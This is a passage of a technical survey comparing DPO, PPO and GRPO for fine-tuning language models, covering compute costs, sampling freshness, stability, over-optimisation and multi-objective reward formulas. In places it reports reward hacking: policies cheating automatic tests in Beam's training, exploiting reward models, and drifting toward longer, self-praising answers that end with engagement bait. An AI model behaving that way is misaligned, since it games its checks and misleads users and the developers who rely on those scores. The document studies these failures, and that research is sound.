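He, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Ultra-DPO*, where they ran several methods on the same four H100 GPUs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue, with responses of at most 256 tokens. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-5.2 judged the trained model's response better than that of the SFT model it started from.

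| Method | Win rate | Elapsed hours | Total GPU-hours | GPU-hours for the policy | GPU-hours for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.4% | 4.68 | 18.70 | 18.70 | 0 |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 6.97 | 27.88 | 27.88 | 0 |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 7.65 | 30.60 | 18.06 | 12.54 |
| PPO | 79.8% | 14.53 | 58.11 | 45.57 | 12.54 |

DPO cost 39% less than GRPO and 68% less than PPO. GRPO's policy stage was slightly cheaper than DPO's, so the whole difference between DPO and GRPO came from training the reward model. A developer who already had a suitable reward model would have saved nothing by choosing DPO. These totals for complete runs show that sampling is affordable when responses are short, but they don't show that GRPO costs the same as DPO per prompt, because the runs may have processed different numbers of prompts.

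DPO used less compute and did not produce a worse model in this experiment. Over three random seeds, DPO averaged a win rate of 84.3%, GRPO 81.6% and PPO 80.9%, though PPO's standard deviation of 3.0 points makes its place in the order uncertain. But on UltraFeedback, a dataset of more varied instructions with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, GRPO won 74.2% of comparisons, PPO 72.5% and DPO 69.1%.

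Ultra-DPO, proposed by He and colleagues, adds a small amount of sampling to DPO. In each training step, it applies the DPO loss to the human pairs and has the policy write two responses per prompt. It scores these responses with DPO's implicit reward, β · d(y), so it needs no reward model. The sampling increased DPO's compute by 49%, and Ultra-DPO had the highest win rate in the table. It also added a setting that training is sensitive to, the weight on the sampled responses. Training was stable at a weight of 0.03. At 0.05 the win rate reached 86.9% and then fell to 54.9% by the end of the run, and at 0.10 it finished at 2.2%.

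### Long agent tasks

Sampling takes more time and compute when the model has to act, wait for a result and act again. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer over many turns. Their method starts from recordings of an expert doing the tasks. At each point in a recording, the model proposes four possible next actions, and the program pairs the expert's action with the most probable wrong one. A DPO-style loss then trains the model to prefer the expert's action. The program never carries out the proposed actions, so it doesn't need a live environment or a complete attempt at the task.

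A training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step with this method and 13.6 times as long with GRPO. The final success rates were 41.4% for this method and 40.0% for GRPO, with overlapping error ranges, compared with 21.7% for SFT. The saving is large per step, but these figures don't cover a whole project. Chen and Yuille attribute the 1.6 figure to the forward passes on the expert action and the wrong action, which suggests that it excludes the time to propose the four candidates. Both methods also relied on the expert recordings. If no such recordings exist, a developer has to pay for them, and this method can't learn from situations that the expert never met.

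*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) gives figures between these cases. For three passes through its data, SFT took 11.0 hours and DPO took 32.6 hours on one H100. GRPO averaged about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or 160 to 320 GPU-hours, about five to ten times as many as DPO. All three used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model frozen. For a small team, fitting a run on one GPU may matter as much as the number of hours, because the team doesn't have to coordinate several GPUs. The GRPO runs used different software from the other two, so the difference in GPU-hours may not be due to the algorithms alone.

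Training agents can also cost money beyond GPU time. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web. Fifty steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees and took roughly a day, at 20 to 30 minutes per step. From published training details, they estimate search fees of over $2,900 and over $4,300 for two other agents trained with reinforcement learning.

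### Who pays for the pairs?

Zhou and colleagues put the search fees for their DPO-trained agent at zero, which is true of the DPO run because it only read stored text. But to make the 21,000 preference pairs, they had an earlier version of the agent attempt each task several times and a strong language model score the attempts. They then paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gives at most four pairs per task. The dataset therefore needed at least 5,250 tasks with four separate attempts at each, or 21,000 attempts in total.

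Zhou and colleagues elsewhere assume 15 searches per attempt and a price of $1 per thousand searches. If the attempts used to create the preference pairs relied on the same paid service, their searches cost about $315, close to the $350 for the GRPO run. The scoring model's fees are extra. DPO moved the expense to an earlier stage and did little to reduce it.

Running the searches before training still has advantages. They can run in parallel without holding up training, so a failed search delays nothing else. The developer can also publish the resulting pairs, as Zhou and colleagues did, or reuse them for a second run with a different β, whereas another GRPO run requires a new set of searches.

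Compute for ordinary chat can be counted the same way. Meng and colleagues' recipe samples five responses to make one preference pair. If one unit is a forward pass and the scoring model is as large as the policy, writing the five responses takes five units, scoring them takes five, and the DPO update on two of them takes eight. The total is 18 units, compared with 30 for GRPO with a group of five. DPO on a ready-made pair would take only eight.

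On a large project, generating data can take more compute than training on it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, reports that the developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to produce data for SFT and DPO and to filter prompts for reinforcement learning. The GPUs were AMD MI250Xs, which are older than the H100, and the total doesn't separate out the hours used for DPO pairs. Even a 1% share would be 49,000 GPU-hours. The DPO training itself took far less compute.

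### Stage costs in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, gives the time for each stage of training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and its extensions took 47 of those days, and post-training took nine.

Trying several learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, so one job used at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or $2,300. An SFT job used eight times as much compute. After the first release, the developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. This extra training used 112,896 GPU-hours and cost about $226,000, roughly a hundred times as much as a DPO job.

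However, the two stages did different work. The developers applied DPO first, then used reinforcement learning on the same model, mainly to improve its reasoning, and continued that second stage for as long as they wanted. The hundredfold difference therefore doesn't show how much more reinforcement learning would require than DPO to change a model's tone or refusals. Lambert adds that the three-week delay was a greater burden than the extra compute.

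The team had delays even with DPO, the simpler method. The DPO jobs needed only 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems.

### Searches, failed runs and staff

A table of GPU-hours usually describes one successful run per method. Developers seldom know the right settings in advance, and a simple method can still need a long search. He and colleagues list the values they searched for each method: six of β and four learning rates for DPO, and five of β and three learning rates for PPO and GRPO. They also tried five learning rates for the reward model. If they ran every combination at the costs in their table, the searches would come to

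- DPO: 24 × 18.70 = 449 GPU-hours
- GRPO: 15 × 18.06 + 5 × 12.54 = 334 GPU-hours
- PPO: 15 × 45.57 + 5 × 12.54 = 746 GPU-hours

DPO would then use a third more compute than GRPO. That difference depends more on how many settings the developer tries than on the algorithms, since a developer could try fewer values of β. But tuning can easily use up the 12 GPU-hours saved on the final run. For SimPO, the list of values for β, γ and the learning rate contains 120 combinations.

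*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports how much compute a thorough hyperparameter search used. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the DPO runs took 1,787 H100-hours and testing the results took another 723. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, testing took more compute than training, at 410 H100-hours compared with 234. The tests included generating responses and having a language model judge them, two steps that DPO avoids during training. A study of settings needs more runs than most developers do, but these totals still leave out the SFT runs and any DPO jobs that crashed or that the researchers cancelled. According to Lambert, the developers of Tülu 3 went through thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models before settling on its recipe.

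DPO doesn't necessarily reduce the separate expense of human labels. In He and colleagues' study, DPO learned from the same 170,000 comparisons as the reward model. Once trained, though, a reward model can score responses to new prompts without new labels, for as long as it stays accurate.

The cost of the staff needed to run a method is the hardest to measure. Some evidence comes from He and colleagues, who had to change a standard PPO program to keep it stable. They gave one reward per response instead of one per token and trained the value model alone for 50 steps before letting the policy change. They penalised responses that never ended, used each batch only once and adjusted the weight on the value model's loss. For DPO and GRPO they used the standard programs from the same library.

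At $2 per GPU-hour, DPO cost $79 less than PPO and $24 less than GRPO. Either sum would pay for very little of an engineer's time. For a model of this size with short answers, the reason to choose DPO over PPO is therefore that there is less to debug. The case for DPO over GRPO is even weaker if the developer has a working program for both.

### Ten thousand GPUs and a fortnightly survey

Beam is at the other extreme. It has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve reinforcement learning jobs that together processed more than 80 million attempts at tasks. The system could use up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generating text, about 4.5 times as many.

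The median attempt at an agent task took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. In roughly one training step in five, at least one attempt had taken over six hours. If the trainer had waited for every attempt in a batch, thousands of GPUs would have sat idle. So the engineers let the trainer and the samplers run independently, and sent the samplers new parameters after every update, even halfway through an attempt, which meant a single attempt could contain text from several versions of the policy. When the trainer used a token, the policy that had generated it was on average five versions out of date.

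This design also required the system to record which version of the model had produced each token. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its 256 subnetworks. Tiny numerical differences between the sampling and training software could change which subnetworks it chose, so the engineers stored the choices made during sampling and reused them in training. Some runs still ran out of memory when too many tokens went to the same subnetworks, even though the texts were within the length limit. DPO has no samplers to keep synchronized with training, so a team that uses it avoids this work.

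Grading needed its own service. For software and terminal tasks, a separate judge model checked attempts that had passed the automatic tests and could reject those that had cheated. The engineers updated its rubric as the policy learned new ways to cheat. One set of writing and planning tasks averaged 21.8 criteria per prompt, so grading a group of 16 responses to such a prompt would take about 350 verdicts.

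Reflection AI also kept paying for new human labels. Every two weeks it collected them on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of responses. At one pair per prompt, that is 1,000 to 1,500 comparisons per round, far fewer than the 170,000 in HH-RLHF. The team used them to recalibrate a judge and a reward model, which then scored many more responses. It needed new labels because the annotators' priorities changed as the model improved. Their overall preference depended most on how fully a response covered the request early on, and later more on whether it stayed focused. A fixed set of DPO pairs would go out of date for the same reason.

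Even with this system, the recipe for helpfulness took several attempts. In the first, the score rose early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model, and in the second, the score stopped improving too soon. Reflection AI mentions 318 post-training runs in its analysis of how behaviour changes during training.

However, Beam's GPU count is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to adjust an assistant's manner. The company did its high-compute reinforcement learning on a specialist model for coding, reasoning and tool use. It used shorter runs for a second specialist, which covered safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness, and then combined the two in a further stage of training.

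### Changing the same behaviour several times

Consider again the developer whose assistant refuses harmless medical questions. The answers are short, so He and colleagues' figures are a reasonable guide for a model of 7 billion parameters. One round of training costs 18.70 GPU-hours with DPO and 30.60 with GRPO, a saving of 39%. If the first attempt makes the assistant too permissive and the second doesn't quite correct it, the developer needs a third. With GRPO, they can keep the reward model, change the weight on over-refusal and repeat only the policy stage:

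- DPO: 3 × 18.70 = 56.1 GPU-hours
- GRPO: 12.54 + 3 × 18.06 = 66.7 GPU-hours

The saving falls to 16%, and the DPO figure doesn't include any new data. Each round of DPO needs pairs that express the corrected preference, and somebody has to write or sample the responses and label them. If the developer wants the pairs to reflect what the latest model does, every round requires fresh sampling and scoring. Semi-online training, which refreshes the samples at intervals during a run, also requires this work.

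The calculation is different for a medical agent that looks up records and consults a drug database over dozens of steps, because each GRPO round repeats all the slow interaction. At the ratio Chen and Yuille measured, one GRPO step takes as long as eight or nine of their DPO-style steps. A small team with good recordings of experts at work could then run several rounds with new pairs in the time that one round of reinforcement learning takes.

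## Does the simpler method give a worse model?

In most controlled comparisons, offline DPO gives a worse model than PPO or GRPO. The gap is under one point on one broad set of benchmarks and about 20 points on one chat test. Much of the gap seems to come from DPO's data, which stay fixed while the policy changes, rather than from the DPO loss itself. When DPO is trained on fresh responses, it does about as well as GRPO.

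### The dispute in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks, while the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, relied on PPO. To investigate, they compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and competitive programming, and concluded that PPO was better on all three.

For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. With iterative DPO, which refreshes the responses between rounds, PPO's lead shrank, to 36% against 28%.

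The difference in programming was much larger. The models were versions of Code Llama 34B trained on CodeContests, a set of competition problems with tests that show whether a program is correct, so neither PPO nor DPO needed a learned reward model. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, tried them all on the public tests, and could then submit ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems and the PPO model 22.4%. The DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Since the model could solve some problems before DPO, a score of zero suggests that this run failed badly, and it's a poor guide to how DPO usually performs.

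PPO could fail too when it was poorly configured. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the first PPO configuration cut the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

Two months later, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller gap. The team trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. The table gives the average score over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. The model scored 56.8 before this training.

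| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points, a statistically significant difference. But changing the dataset moved DPO's score by up to 6.3 points, and DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets. A developer would have gained more from spending money on better preference pairs than on PPO.

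The gap between PPO and DPO also varies by skill. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, which contains votes from volunteers. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Training on this dataset lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were on average 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

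### Does the reward model help, or do the fresh samples?

Switching from DPO on human pairs to PPO usually adds both a reward model and fresh samples from the model as it trains, so comparing the two methods can't show which addition helped. Either can be used without the other. Some versions of DPO use a reward model to rank responses from the starting model but take no fresh samples. Ultra-DPO takes fresh samples but has no separate reward model.

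Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss (IPO) throughout and changed where the responses came from. They ran the comparison on four datasets, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. In the offline runs, the policy learned directly from stored pairs of responses that this model had labelled. In the online runs, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs, then labelled new pairs that the policy wrote during training. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

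The researchers plotted the policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT model. The online runs reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally won more often at the same KL divergence, even though the researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs.

The online runs still had both advantages, a preference model and fresh samples. To separate them, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run and used the pairs to train another policy offline. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the first policy's updates and produces the same policy. Shuffling the pairs keeps the responses and labels the same, but most of them no longer match the policy's current stage of training.

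Training on the shuffled pairs was little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. The preference model's labels and the wider range of responses therefore explain little of the gap on the other three datasets, and the timing of the samples matters more. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples can be slightly out of date.

### How often to refresh the samples

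In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how recent the training samples need to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied the number of training steps between updates to the copy of the model that generated the responses. Offline DPO never updated this copy, while online DPO updated it after every step. The researchers also ran GRPO.

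All the methods used the same scorer for a given task. The mathematics scorer was a program that compared the final answer with a known solution, and the chat scorer was an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The scores in the chat columns below are from GPT-4o as judge.

| Method | Steps between updates | MATH-500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
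| Offline DPO | No updates | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not run | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO used the same reward model and loss as online DPO but scored 23 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics the gap was five points, and updating the sampler every 100 steps closed it. Updating this infrequently is useful because a developer can generate all the responses for the next 100 steps in parallel.

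With fresh samples, the choice between DPO and GRPO made little difference. GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, while online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2. With an older version of GPT-4 as judge, online DPO scored higher on both.

The chat result may overstate the harm from old samples. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, so each prompt was used about 48 times. If offline DPO kept reusing the same responses, it had far less variety to learn from than the other methods, and some of its deficit may come from repetition. A developer with 100,000 stored pairs would have less of this problem.

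Fresh sampling also made training less stable. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO runs often diverged suddenly until they changed an optimiser setting. In mathematics, online DPO sometimes drifted towards extremely short answers, and they prevented this by updating the reference model along with the sampler.

### Three algorithms with the same reward model

Bhaskar and colleagues compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on the same 7,560 prompts, with the same reward model. For DPO, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt before training began, so the responses became less representative of its current outputs as training changed it, though the paper describes this method as on-policy. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing, instruction-following and knowledge, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

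| Starting point | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with SFT | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT | 37.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with SFT | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with SFT | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 1.4 | 4.3 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretraining only | 10.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 36.4 |

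In the first four rows, GRPO beat DPO by about five points on average. Both methods used the same reward model, so having one can't explain the gap. The loss, learning rate and freshness of the samples all differed, so we can't identify the cause from this experiment alone. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO and GRPO perform about equally, which suggests that freshness was an important part of the cause.

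Offline sampling is especially weak in the last two rows. A model with only pretraining seldom writes a good answer, so most of its pairs compare two poor answers. DPO raised Llama's score by only three points, while GRPO raised it by 27 because its samples improved along with the policy. But fresh samples don't guarantee success. On Qwen2.5, PPO left the model slightly worse than before, and DPO scored 13 points higher than PPO.

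### Why old responses hold a model back

One explanation is coverage, or how well the stored responses represent what the policy might write. Raheja and Pochhi define it using a ratio, which is how often the policy gives a response divided by how often the process that produced the data gives it. If a policy always gives an answer that makes up one in a thousand stored responses, the ratio is 1,000. The theorem that offline methods need broader data than online ones sets a limit on the average of this ratio.

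Xu and colleagues tested what happens to responses that are missing from the data, using an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from moving far towards them.

They found a similar problem with real data. After DPO on a set of safety comparisons, a Llama 2 7B model previously trained on general instructions gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time. When they fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the same set before DPO, so that it started closer to the data, the rate rose to 71.8%. Several rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, though PPO's responses were more helpful.

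Coverage isn't the whole explanation, because the shuffled pairs in Tang and colleagues' experiment had the same coverage as the online run. When Tang and colleagues trained the offline policy on better responses, taken from the end of successful online runs, it improved only slightly on the SFT model. Offline training worked better when the responses were close to what the starting policy would write, as in the first stage of an online run.

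A second explanation is that the policy's mistakes change during training. Suppose the assistant that refuses too many medical questions is trained on pairs in which a clear answer beats a refusal. After a few hundred steps, it may have stopped refusing but started giving vague answers that tell every user to see a doctor. None of the stored pairs penalises vagueness, so further training on them won't correct this. With fresh sampling, the vague answers would appear in the next batch, and a good reward model would score them low.

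This explanation fits another of Tang and colleagues' findings. They used each trained policy to predict which response in a stored pair the judge preferred. The offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time and the online policies often less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Offline training had taught the policies to distinguish between stored responses, but this ability carried over poorly to writing new ones. A developer who monitors only DPO's accuracy on preference pairs could therefore miss a drop in the quality of the model's responses.

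### When both responses become less likely

A third explanation is likelihood displacement, in which DPO widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses while making both less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than either.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses in the original data became less likely in every run, most clearly in the offline ones. This also happened in online runs that improved the model, so whether such a drop is harmful depends on which responses become more likely instead.

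In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) describe a case where DPO made a model less safe. They wanted Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests, so they had it write two responses to each request and trained it with DPO to prefer the better one. For most requests, both responses were refusals. The training pushed probability away from refusals in general, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

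They attribute this to the similarity between the two responses. If the network represents two refusals in nearly the same way, lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations largely prevented the problem. The responses came from the model itself, so sampling once from the starting model is not enough to avoid displacement. A developer who wants to improve the tone of refusals to dangerous requests would naturally collect pairs of similar refusals, and should check the refusal rate throughout training.

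Displacement can't explain every gap between offline and online training. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no large fall in the probabilities of chosen responses in their online and semi-online mathematics runs. They also added an SFT term to the loss to raise those probabilities directly, but it didn't help.

### When a higher reward gives a worse model

One argument for simple methods is that PPO and GRPO are good at finding a reward model's mistakes. Bhaskar and colleagues showed this by adding a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The share of the reasoning model's responses containing the word rose from 1% to 96% after 70 steps of GRPO.

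Ordinary reward models have less obvious faults. After GRPO with the normal reward, the same researchers' models wrote about 170 more words per response, and more often praised their own answers and ended with an offer meant to keep the user talking. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that responses grew longer in their online chat runs. They chose among saved versions of the model using a score adjusted for length, which reduced the problem but did not remove its cause.

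A reward model may also fail to measure something the developer cares about. IFEval tests whether a model obeys exact instructions, such as not using commas. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, DPO scored 5 to 12 points higher than GRPO on this test for all four models that had been through SFT. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward model, which doesn't reliably detect whether a response has followed such instructions. GRPO increased the reward more effectively, so it did more damage to a skill the reward didn't measure.

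The choice of reward model can matter more than the choice of algorithm. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with their usual reward model, it averaged 35.4 on three chat benchmarks using GRPO and 21.7 using DPO. With a weaker reward model, GRPO's average fell to 14.8. Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion parameters. PPO's overall average rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because of better mathematics scores.

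A developer can sometimes recover the lost performance by adding a second source of reward. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on chat alone with online DPO, and its MATH-500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. When they trained on chat and mathematics together, using the reward model for chat and the answer checker for mathematics, the MATH-500 score rose to 57.3 and the chat scores were slightly higher than with chat training alone.

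Training without a reward model can still lead to over-optimisation, in which further training raises the training objective but makes the model worse. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the win rates of both offline and online policies rose at first and then fell as the policies moved further from the SFT model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with DPO and similar methods. Quality often began to fall before the first pass through the data was complete.

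Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They prove that any policy PPO can reach by exploiting a reward model trained on a set of pairs also minimises the DPO loss on those pairs. If the labellers favoured long answers, for example, both methods can produce a model that writes long answers.

### Strong and weak pairs

Offline DPO can still greatly improve a model even when none of the responses come from it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, taking each chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter model and each rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their model matched Tülu 3 8B on a set of 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3's developers used much stronger models, including GPT-4o, to produce their preference data.

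The chosen responses came from a model weaker than the one in training, so imitating them was unlikely to help much. The useful information was in the difference, or delta, between the stronger and weaker responses. Olmo 3 applied the same idea, taking chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Further SFT on the chosen responses alone made the Olmo model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it.

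This helps a small team, because it can build such pairs without human labels, a reward model or sampling from its own policy. But the policy can only learn from differences between the two models. If both refuse the same harmless medical questions, the pairs won't train the policy to answer them. Olmo 3's developers also used reinforcement learning after DPO, so they evidently expected fresh samples to add something.

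### Comparisons that nobody has run

The table shows what differed between the methods in each experiment. A single difference makes the result much easier to interpret.

| Comparison | Reward signal | Freshness of samples | Loss | Largest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue: DPO and PPO | Different | Different | Different | 7 billion |
| Xu and colleagues, programming: DPO and PPO | Same | Different | Different | 34 billion |
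| Ivison and colleagues: DPO and PPO | Different | Different | Different | 13 billion |
| Tang and colleagues: original and shuffled order | Same | Different | Same | 0.77 billion |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: offline and online DPO | Same | Different | Same | 8 billion |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: online DPO and GRPO | Same | Same | Different | 8 billion |
| Bhaskar and colleagues: DPO and GRPO | Same | Different | Different | 8 billion |

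None of these experiments changes only the reward signal, so the evidence that fresh samples help is stronger than the evidence that a separate reward model helps. Ultra-DPO, a method from He and colleagues, beat GRPO on HH-RLHF without a separate reward model, but it also used a different loss.

The two experiments that isolate the effect of freshness used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the 2026 comparison by He and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model. Meta has reported that DPO did better than PPO for Llama 3, which has versions of up to 405 billion parameters, but it has not published a controlled comparison. A developer working at that scale has to rely on private tests or extrapolate from models about fifty times smaller.

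## How are several objectives specified in one training run?

Most experiments that compare DPO with PPO or GRPO train on one overall score or preference, but a deployed assistant has to be helpful, safe and accurate. A developer can leave the balance between these objectives to the labellers, or score each objective separately and combine the scores with a formula. Separate scores let the developer change the balance without new labels. Whether the trained model reflects the new balance depends on the formula and on how hard each objective is to satisfy.

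### What one preference label leaves out

Suppose a user asks whether they can take a sleeping pill after a few drinks. Response A goes into detail but barely mentions that the combination can slow breathing. Response B has less detail and a clear warning. A reward model for helpfulness gives A 2 and B 1, and a reward model for safety gives A 0 and B 1.5. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are

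A: 2w

B: w + 1.5(1 − w) = 1.5 − 0.5w

A wins only if w, the weight on helpfulness, is more than 0.6. A labeller who sets w at 0.7 picks A, and one who sets it at 0.5 picks B.

The preference pair records only the winner. If the developer later changes w from 0.7 to 0.5, the label on this pair should flip, but the labels on many other pairs should stay the same. For example, response C, with scores of 2 and 1, beats response B at either weight. A DPO dataset doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the developer would have to send both pairs back to the labellers. If the developer has saved the scores, a program can recalculate the totals in seconds, and only the training has to be repeated.

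The developer can also ask for one label per objective, so response A might win on helpfulness and response B on safety. These labels show that the objectives conflict, but not by how much.

### Nine attributes and one factor

A single label loses more information when the objectives disagree more often. Reflection AI measured this disagreement while training Beam. Its annotators rated responses from 1 to 5 on nine attributes (safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone) and chose which of two responses they preferred overall. The company then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain why ratings rise and fall together. One "quality" factor dominated. Its correlation with overall preference was 0.95, so a linear fit would explain about 90% of the variation in preferences. The Bradley-Terry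 assumption of one hidden score therefore fits ordinary conversation well.

The weights of individual attributes still shifted from coverage towards focus as the model improved. The fit can stay good despite large shifts if good responses are usually good in most respects, because many different weightings then produce nearly the same ranking. The weights matter for responses on which the attributes conflict, and a developer who wants to adjust the balance cares mostly about those responses. Annotators could also mark safety as not applicable, so the correlation is weak evidence about rare cases like the sleeping pill.

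Reflection AI's reward for helpfulness fits this pattern. A judge model compared each response with a fixed alternative, using all nine attributes, and gave one overall verdict on a five-level scale. Another grader flagged unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and a third flagged withheld content, such as an unwarranted refusal. The engineers multiplied the verdict by a penalty factor for each of these two graders, and weighted each flag according to how often human labels confirmed it. They also subtracted a penalty for length, because the judge favoured long answers.

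### Sums, switches, limits and gates

The commonest formula is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

A weighted sum turns several scores into the single reward that PPO and GRPO expect, so the rest of the program can stay the same. The weights reflect the developer's priorities only if the scores are on comparable scales. If safety scores vary by ten points between responses and helpfulness scores by two, then with equal weights, safety mostly determines which response gets the higher reward.

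A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise that the developer wants. Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal scores 0 and 10, and a careful partial answer scores 4 and 4. The partial answer totals 4 at every weight, while the better of the other two always totals at least 5, so no choice of w makes the partial answer score highest.

For Llama 2, which it released in 2023, Meta used a switch. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, each with scores between 0 and 1, and combined them as follows:

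R = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

If a response to an untagged prompt scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, its reward is 0.10. If its safety score rises to 0.16, its reward becomes 0.90. Meta then rescaled the result before running PPO. The developer adjusts this system by moving the threshold or changing which prompts have tags. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness has no effect on the reward, so a polite refusal of a harmless medication question can get as high a reward as a good answer. A developer with too many medical refusals would want to check the tags early on.

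*Safe RLHF* (2023) replaced the fixed weight with a limit. A reward model r learns helpfulness from one set of labels, and a cost model c learns harmfulness from another. In the form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives, training maximises the average of r subject to

average of c ≤ d

where d is a limit that the developer chooses. PPO cannot enforce a limit directly, so it maximises r − λ(c − d), alongside the usual KL penalty, and the program adjusts λ as training goes on. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the rule as

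ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · J

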